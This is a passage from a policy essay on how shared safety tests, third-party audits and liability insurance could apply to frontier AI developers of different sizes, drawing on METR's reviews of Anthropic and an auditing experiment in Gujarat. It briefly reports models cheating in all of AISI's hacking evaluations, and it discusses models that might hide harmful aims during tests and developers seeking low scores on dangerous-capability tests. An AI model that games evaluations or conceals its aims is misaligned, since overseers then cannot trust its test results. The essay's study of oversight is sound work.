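Free testing might only replace work that a developer would have paid for. The judgment-proof firm in the theory section, for example, had $50 million of assets, spent $1.6 million on care and left a 2% chance of an accident. If a government gives it $1 million worth of exactly the care it was already buying, the firm cuts its own spending to $600,000. The risk stays at 2%, and the owners gain $1 million at public expense.

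Now suppose that a shared tool instead makes each dollar of care twice as effective. The chance of an accident becomes 0.1*e*^(−2*x*), and the firm's best choice is

*x* = ½ · ln(2 × 0.1 × 50) = ½ · ln 10 ≈ 1.15.

The firm again spends less, $1.15 million instead of $1.6 million, but the risk falls from 2% to 1%. So a shared tool hasn't necessarily failed when a developer cuts its own budget.

Public bodies can limit the waste by offering what developers would not otherwise buy. For a large developer, that means classified tests or an independent check, because a company with Anthropic's cash can pay for ordinary evaluations. For a small developer that does no dangerous-capability testing, even an ordinary evaluation adds something, because it displaces no spending. Lawmakers could also keep requiring each developer to do the work that can't be shared, such as incident response, so that a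 developer can't treat a free test as its whole safety programme.

### Training for the test

Once a test is public, a developer can train its model to pass it. Many of the ready-made tests for Inspect are open benchmarks, so a high score might mean only that the model has seen the answers. On dangerous-capability tests, a developer that wants to avoid extra duties would instead prefer a low score.

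Testers can reduce both problems by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly. MLCommons uses hidden prompts for its official grades, which outsiders rely on to judge a model, and separate public prompts that developers can use to find faults. Secrecy also means small developers can't run the hidden test themselves and have to wait for someone to run it for them. Models can also cheat without the developer's help. AISI found that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so testers have to read logs as well as scores.

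### Who sets the standard

Large members of a shared scheme may write rules that suit themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's board consists of representatives of its members, all of them giants or close to it. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a further standards body, modelled on the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. All three founders could easily meet a standard that assumes a large safety department, but a firm of 50 people would struggle to.

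Large companies know most about the dangers and can pay for the tests. Both facts are often used to argue for giving these companies control, but neither makes it necessary. A government institute runs Inspect, which anyone may copy or change, and more than 240 people have contributed to it. In the example of 20 developers, the members could divide the building cost by revenue and still give each firm one vote. Firm A would then pay 91% of the cost for 5% of the votes, and it might refuse. A government that wanted small developers to have a say could pay the $5 million itself.

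## Outside auditors and insurers

A free government test can find a dangerous ability in a small developer's model, but someone still has to check that the developer fixes the problem and keeps its other promises. Private auditors could do that, and insurers could charge for the remaining risk. A modest audit would cost most small developers near the frontier well under 1% of revenue. The harder problems are finding an independent auditor and an insurer able to cover a catastrophe.

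### What an AI safety audit examines

A third-party auditor is an outside body that checks a developer's safety claims or practices. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much there can be to check. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, rests on eight main claims. For example, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, that its safeguards would probably stop many of the possible catastrophes, and that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

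Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. An auditor can test whether monitoring works by slipping 100 dangerous actions into the logs and counting the alarms. But there is no agreed method for testing whether a model has harmful aims that it hides during tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but was writing in a personal capacity.

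An audit of a small developer could be much simpler. The auditor might rerun a sample of the developer's tests, try known jailbreaks, check who can copy the model's weights, and call the emergency number at night to see whether someone answers.

An auditor who sees only published documents can check whether they contradict each other, but not whether they are true. To verify them, the auditor needs access that outsiders don't normally have: raw test results, incident logs, interviews with staff and a version of the model without its safeguards.

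### Who pays the auditor

Most auditors are paid by the company they audit, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor makes $30,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years. An honest but damaging report could cost the auditor $150,000. If a false report has a 2% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost $1 million in lost business, the expected penalty is only $20,000, so the auditor is better off lying. Raising the chance of exposure to 20% would remove that incentive, because the expected penalty would be $200,000. Another solution is to stop clients from choosing their auditors, so that a damaging report no longer puts the $150,000 at risk.

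Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested both solutions together in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, each with less than about $2 million of capital. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years.

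| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central fund, $900 |
| Unannounced rechecks to keep auditors honest | None | 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles from their boilers. Independent engineers measured the same plants and found that 59% exceeded it. Many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements, since an honest audit of a typical plant cost about $800, far more than plants were paying.

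The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors can't explain the whole improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The average depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the usual system, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the effect.

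Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of them, and it saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

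All the plants were small or medium-sized, so this is better evidence than most on whether small firms respond to audits. But much of an AI audit consists of judgments that a second team can't repeat as easily as an engineer can measure a chimney again ten days later with the same equipment. Paying auditors centrally would work for AI today, but rechecks would work only for the parts of an audit that another team could redo, such as jailbreak tests and searches of incident logs.

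### METR at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the most detailed published AI audits. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

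The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its argument but had little means of checking its facts. The internal version did include examples missing from the public one, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

METR had much better access for its next two reviews, published on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

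Better access did not let the public see more of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that redactions had happened and whether they mattered to its conclusions, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible, partly because outsiders otherwise can't tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

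Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is an odd choice by that standard, because it has a large business partnership with Anthropic and sells services built on Claude.

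Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough either. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take back any authority it gives METR.

I think the objection about authority is the most serious. METR's willingness to call a report inadequate is good evidence that it doesn't approve reports automatically. But Anthropic could end METR's access after a bad review, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. A small developer could also drop its auditor, and people would be less likely to notice.

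### Licensed verifiers and audit laws

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants audits of this kind to become normal across the industry. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. AVERI develops standards and doesn't plan to sell audits. Its proposed scale has four levels of assurance, from short reviews with limited access to checks strong enough to support a treaty between rival countries.

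Others want governments to license private bodies to check AI developers' safety. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments set the safety outcomes they want and require each company to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make such oversight voluntary and protect developers that opt in from some lawsuits.

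Both plans let a developer choose its own verifier, so verifiers might compete to be lenient. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but Gujarat had that power too. Gujarat also made audit teams renew their certification every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet auditors still falsely reported almost a third of readings as compliant. Licensing probably works well only if verifiers are centrally assigned and their work is rechecked.

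Ball's plan would also appeal least to the small developers that have the least reason to be careful. It offers protection from lawsuits, which is valuable to a company that could pay damages but worth little to one that couldn't.

Current law requires little auditing of frontier developers. California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't make them hire any. An earlier version would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause. In Europe, developers of the most powerful models can sign a voluntary code of practice that commits them to outside evaluation. The code exempts models similar to one already shown to be safe, and developers that can't find a qualified evaluator after searching for one. In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits, but only of developers above its revenue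 and spending thresholds.

Audit requirements also need enforcement. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get a yearly bias audit of software that largely decides whom they hire or promote. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found audit results on the websites of only 18. The law lets employers judge whether it covers their software, so missing results don't prove a violation.

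### Could a small developer buy an audit?

Audits of frontier models have no standard price, and consultants rarely publish their fees. A rough estimate based on staff time is $450,000 a year per specialist, which is the earlier figure of $300,000 plus 50% for overhead and profit. AVERI's budget is similar. At its launch it was seeking $13 million for 14 staff over two years, or about $460,000 per person per year.

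| Type of audit | Assumed work | Cost | Share of $2 million revenue | Share of $50 million | Share of $300 million (Moonshot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of documents | Three people for two weeks | $50,000 | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Review with tests | Four people for a month | $150,000 | 7.5% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Team inside the company | Six people for a year | $2.7 million | 135% | 5.4% | 0.9% |

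Moonshot could afford any of these. A developer with $50 million of revenue could afford a review with tests, but a permanent team would be a serious burden. A startup with $2 million of revenue would struggle to pay for even a month of testing, unless it had investors' money. Preparing for an audit also takes the developer's staff time, which the table doesn't include.

Finding an auditor may be harder than paying one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR placed six people at Anthropic. Placing six at each of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would take 54 people with rare skills, not counting auditors for smaller developers. METR's earlier pilot, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

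If a law suddenly required every frontier developer to get an audit, the largest companies could outbid the rest for the few good auditors. Small developers might have to hire someone who knows little about AI or wait for a good auditor, which could delay a release by months. Lawmakers could avoid this by starting with short reviews and adding more demanding ones as auditors train more staff.

### How insurance could replace missing assets

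Insurance deals with a different problem, a judgment-proof firm's weak incentive to prevent harm. If the law requires such a firm to buy insurance, and the insurer charges according to risk, the firm pays for the possible harm in advance.

Take the judgment-proof firm from the theory section, which has $50 million of assets and could cause $1,000 million of harm. With *x* million dollars of care, its chance of an accident is 0.1*e*^(−*x*). An insurer that covers all the harm and can see how careful the firm is would charge at least

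1,000 × 0.1*e*^(−*x*) = 100*e*^(−*x*) million dollars.

The firm now chooses *x* to minimise *x* + 100*e*^(−*x*), which gives *x* = ln 100 ≈ 4.6, the same as a rich firm would spend. The premium is $1 million, so the firm's total cost rises from $2.6 million without insurance to $5.6 million. It would no longer launch the product from the earlier example, which earns $5 million but isn't worth its total cost.

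Partial cover also makes an accident less likely. If the firm has to buy $100 million of cover and still risks its own $50 million, it spends ln 15 ≈ 2.7 million dollars on care, which lowers its chance of an accident from 2% to about 0.7%.

All of this depends on the insurer seeing *x*. Suppose the insurer covers the whole loss and charges the same premium however careful the firm is. Spending more on care then saves the firm nothing, so the firm spends nothing on it, and the chance of an accident rises to 10%. Economists call this moral hazard. A premium that covered the risk would now be $100 million, twice what the firm owns.

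An insurer can reduce moral hazard by inspecting the firm it insures, setting conditions or leaving the firm to pay part of each loss. Trout describes insurers that have audited their customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules, but also others that underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to meet requirements only on paper and hide information. Whether insurance makes an industry safer depends on which kind of behavior is more profitable for the insurer.

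### What insurers can and can't price

Insurers can price frequent, modest harms fairly well. Amir and colleagues propose insurance for AI legal advice in which compensation follows fixed procedures and premiums depend on how often the service makes mistakes. Suppose a startup advises 100,000 people a year and one in 1,000 loses $2,000 because of an error. The insurer would expect about 100 claims a year totaling $200,000, or $2 per customer. After one year it would know the error rate to within about 20%, and a startup that halved its errors could save $100,000 a year.

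Catastrophes don't produce such data. If ten developers operate for five years without a catastrophe, the true risk for each developer could be as high as 6% a year (at 95% confidence), or one in 10,000. The fair premium for $1 billion of cover would be $60 million in the first case and $100,000 in the second. Insurers do sell some cover for nuclear accidents, terrorism and pandemics, all of which Trout examines as precedents, so a lack of data doesn't make insurance impossible. But the price depends heavily on the insurer's judgment, and a small developer with no record may get the worst price.

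Insurers also face the risk that many losses happen at once. Imagine 1,000 small firms, each with a 1% chance per year of causing $10 million of damage. The expected losses are $100 million a year. If the accidents are unrelated, an insurer with $200 million could pay all the claims in more than 99 years out of 100. If all the firms have built on the same open-weight model and one flaw affects them all, the expected losses are the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion, which would bankrupt it.

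The AI insurance policies now on sale mostly cover everyday failures at businesses that use AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla arranged one through the Lloyd's of London market that could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, combines insurance for AI agents with its own safety standard and audits. This combination is promising for small firms because one audit can satisfy both the insurer and the customers.

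Some insurers are moving to exclude AI risks. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The largest developers can't get enough cover either. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. Cover of $300 million would pay for 0.3% of the losses from a $100 billion catastrophe.

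### A mutual for the largest developers

Trout concludes that a broad requirement to buy ordinary insurance would do little good, because liability, customers and reputation already give firms some reason to avoid small accidents. Trout would instead require developers to insure against the catastrophes that normal policies exclude, through a single specialised insurer. Ideally this insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers, so each developer would have a reason to watch the others because it would help pay for their accidents. Trout would also bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, because the risk would stay with the developer.

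A single insurer wouldn't have to cut prices to keep customers, and it could learn from every developer's near misses. But Trout envisions a mutual of a few major developers, and if they owned the only insurer, they could set what everyone else must pay to enter the market. A mutual run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might refuse to cover open-weight models, for example. It might have good safety reasons, but refusing would also remove its owners' cheapest competitors.

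American nuclear operators already share risk in a similar way. Each buys about $500 million of cover per site, and if an accident costs more than that, they would all contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. This works because most operators are big companies that can pay after an accident. A small AI developer might be bankrupt by then, so the other members would want it to pay more in advance.

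### Keeping small developers in the market

Audit fees and insurance premiums are both a heavier burden for small firms, but not always an unfair one. A high premium for a dangerous model reflects the harm it might do to other people, and if a developer can't afford that premium, the public has been covering part of its costs. As with the Texas drilling bond, it would be a benefit if some developers left the market. This reasoning doesn't justify the fixed cost of an audit, which depends little on how dangerous the developer is.

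Minimum cover can also be unfair when insurers can't tell which models are dangerous. Suppose a law requires $100 million of cover and an insurer that knows little about AI charges everyone 1%, or $1 million. That is 0.01% of revenue for the hypothetical Firm A, which has revenue of $10 billion, and 2% for Firm B, which has $50 million. If the true chance of a full claim against Firm B is only one in 10,000, its fair premium is $10,000. The other $990,000 protects Firm A from competition without making anyone safer. A cheap test showing that Firm B's model is too weak to do much harm would save the firm far more than it cost.

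Pooled fees could share audit costs more fairly and make auditors more honest. Developers would pay into a central fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would assign the auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment. Suppose Firm A and 19 firms like Firm B each need a $150,000 audit. The total is $3 million, of which each small firm would pay about $14,000 and Firm A about $2.7 million. Firm A would pay 18 times the cost of its own audit and would surely object. The Gujarat experiment didn't test whether such a levy is workable, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

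A public subsidy would avoid that fight. Auditing 30 small developers a year at $150,000 each would cost $4.5 million, a small sum for a government. The subsidy should cover audits, not premiums, because subsidised premiums would bring back the problem that insurance is meant to solve. The government should also choose the auditors, or it would be paying for the same lenient reports that Gujarat's factories bought.

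Audits, like testing duties, should depend on what a model can do. A startup whose model shows no dangerous abilities in a free government test might need only a short review of its documents, or no audit at all. A developer with a model as strong as Kimi K3 should get a review that includes tests, whatever its revenue, and an open-weight developer should get it before publishing the weights. Qualified auditors are scarce, and this would also leave more of them for the models that need them most.
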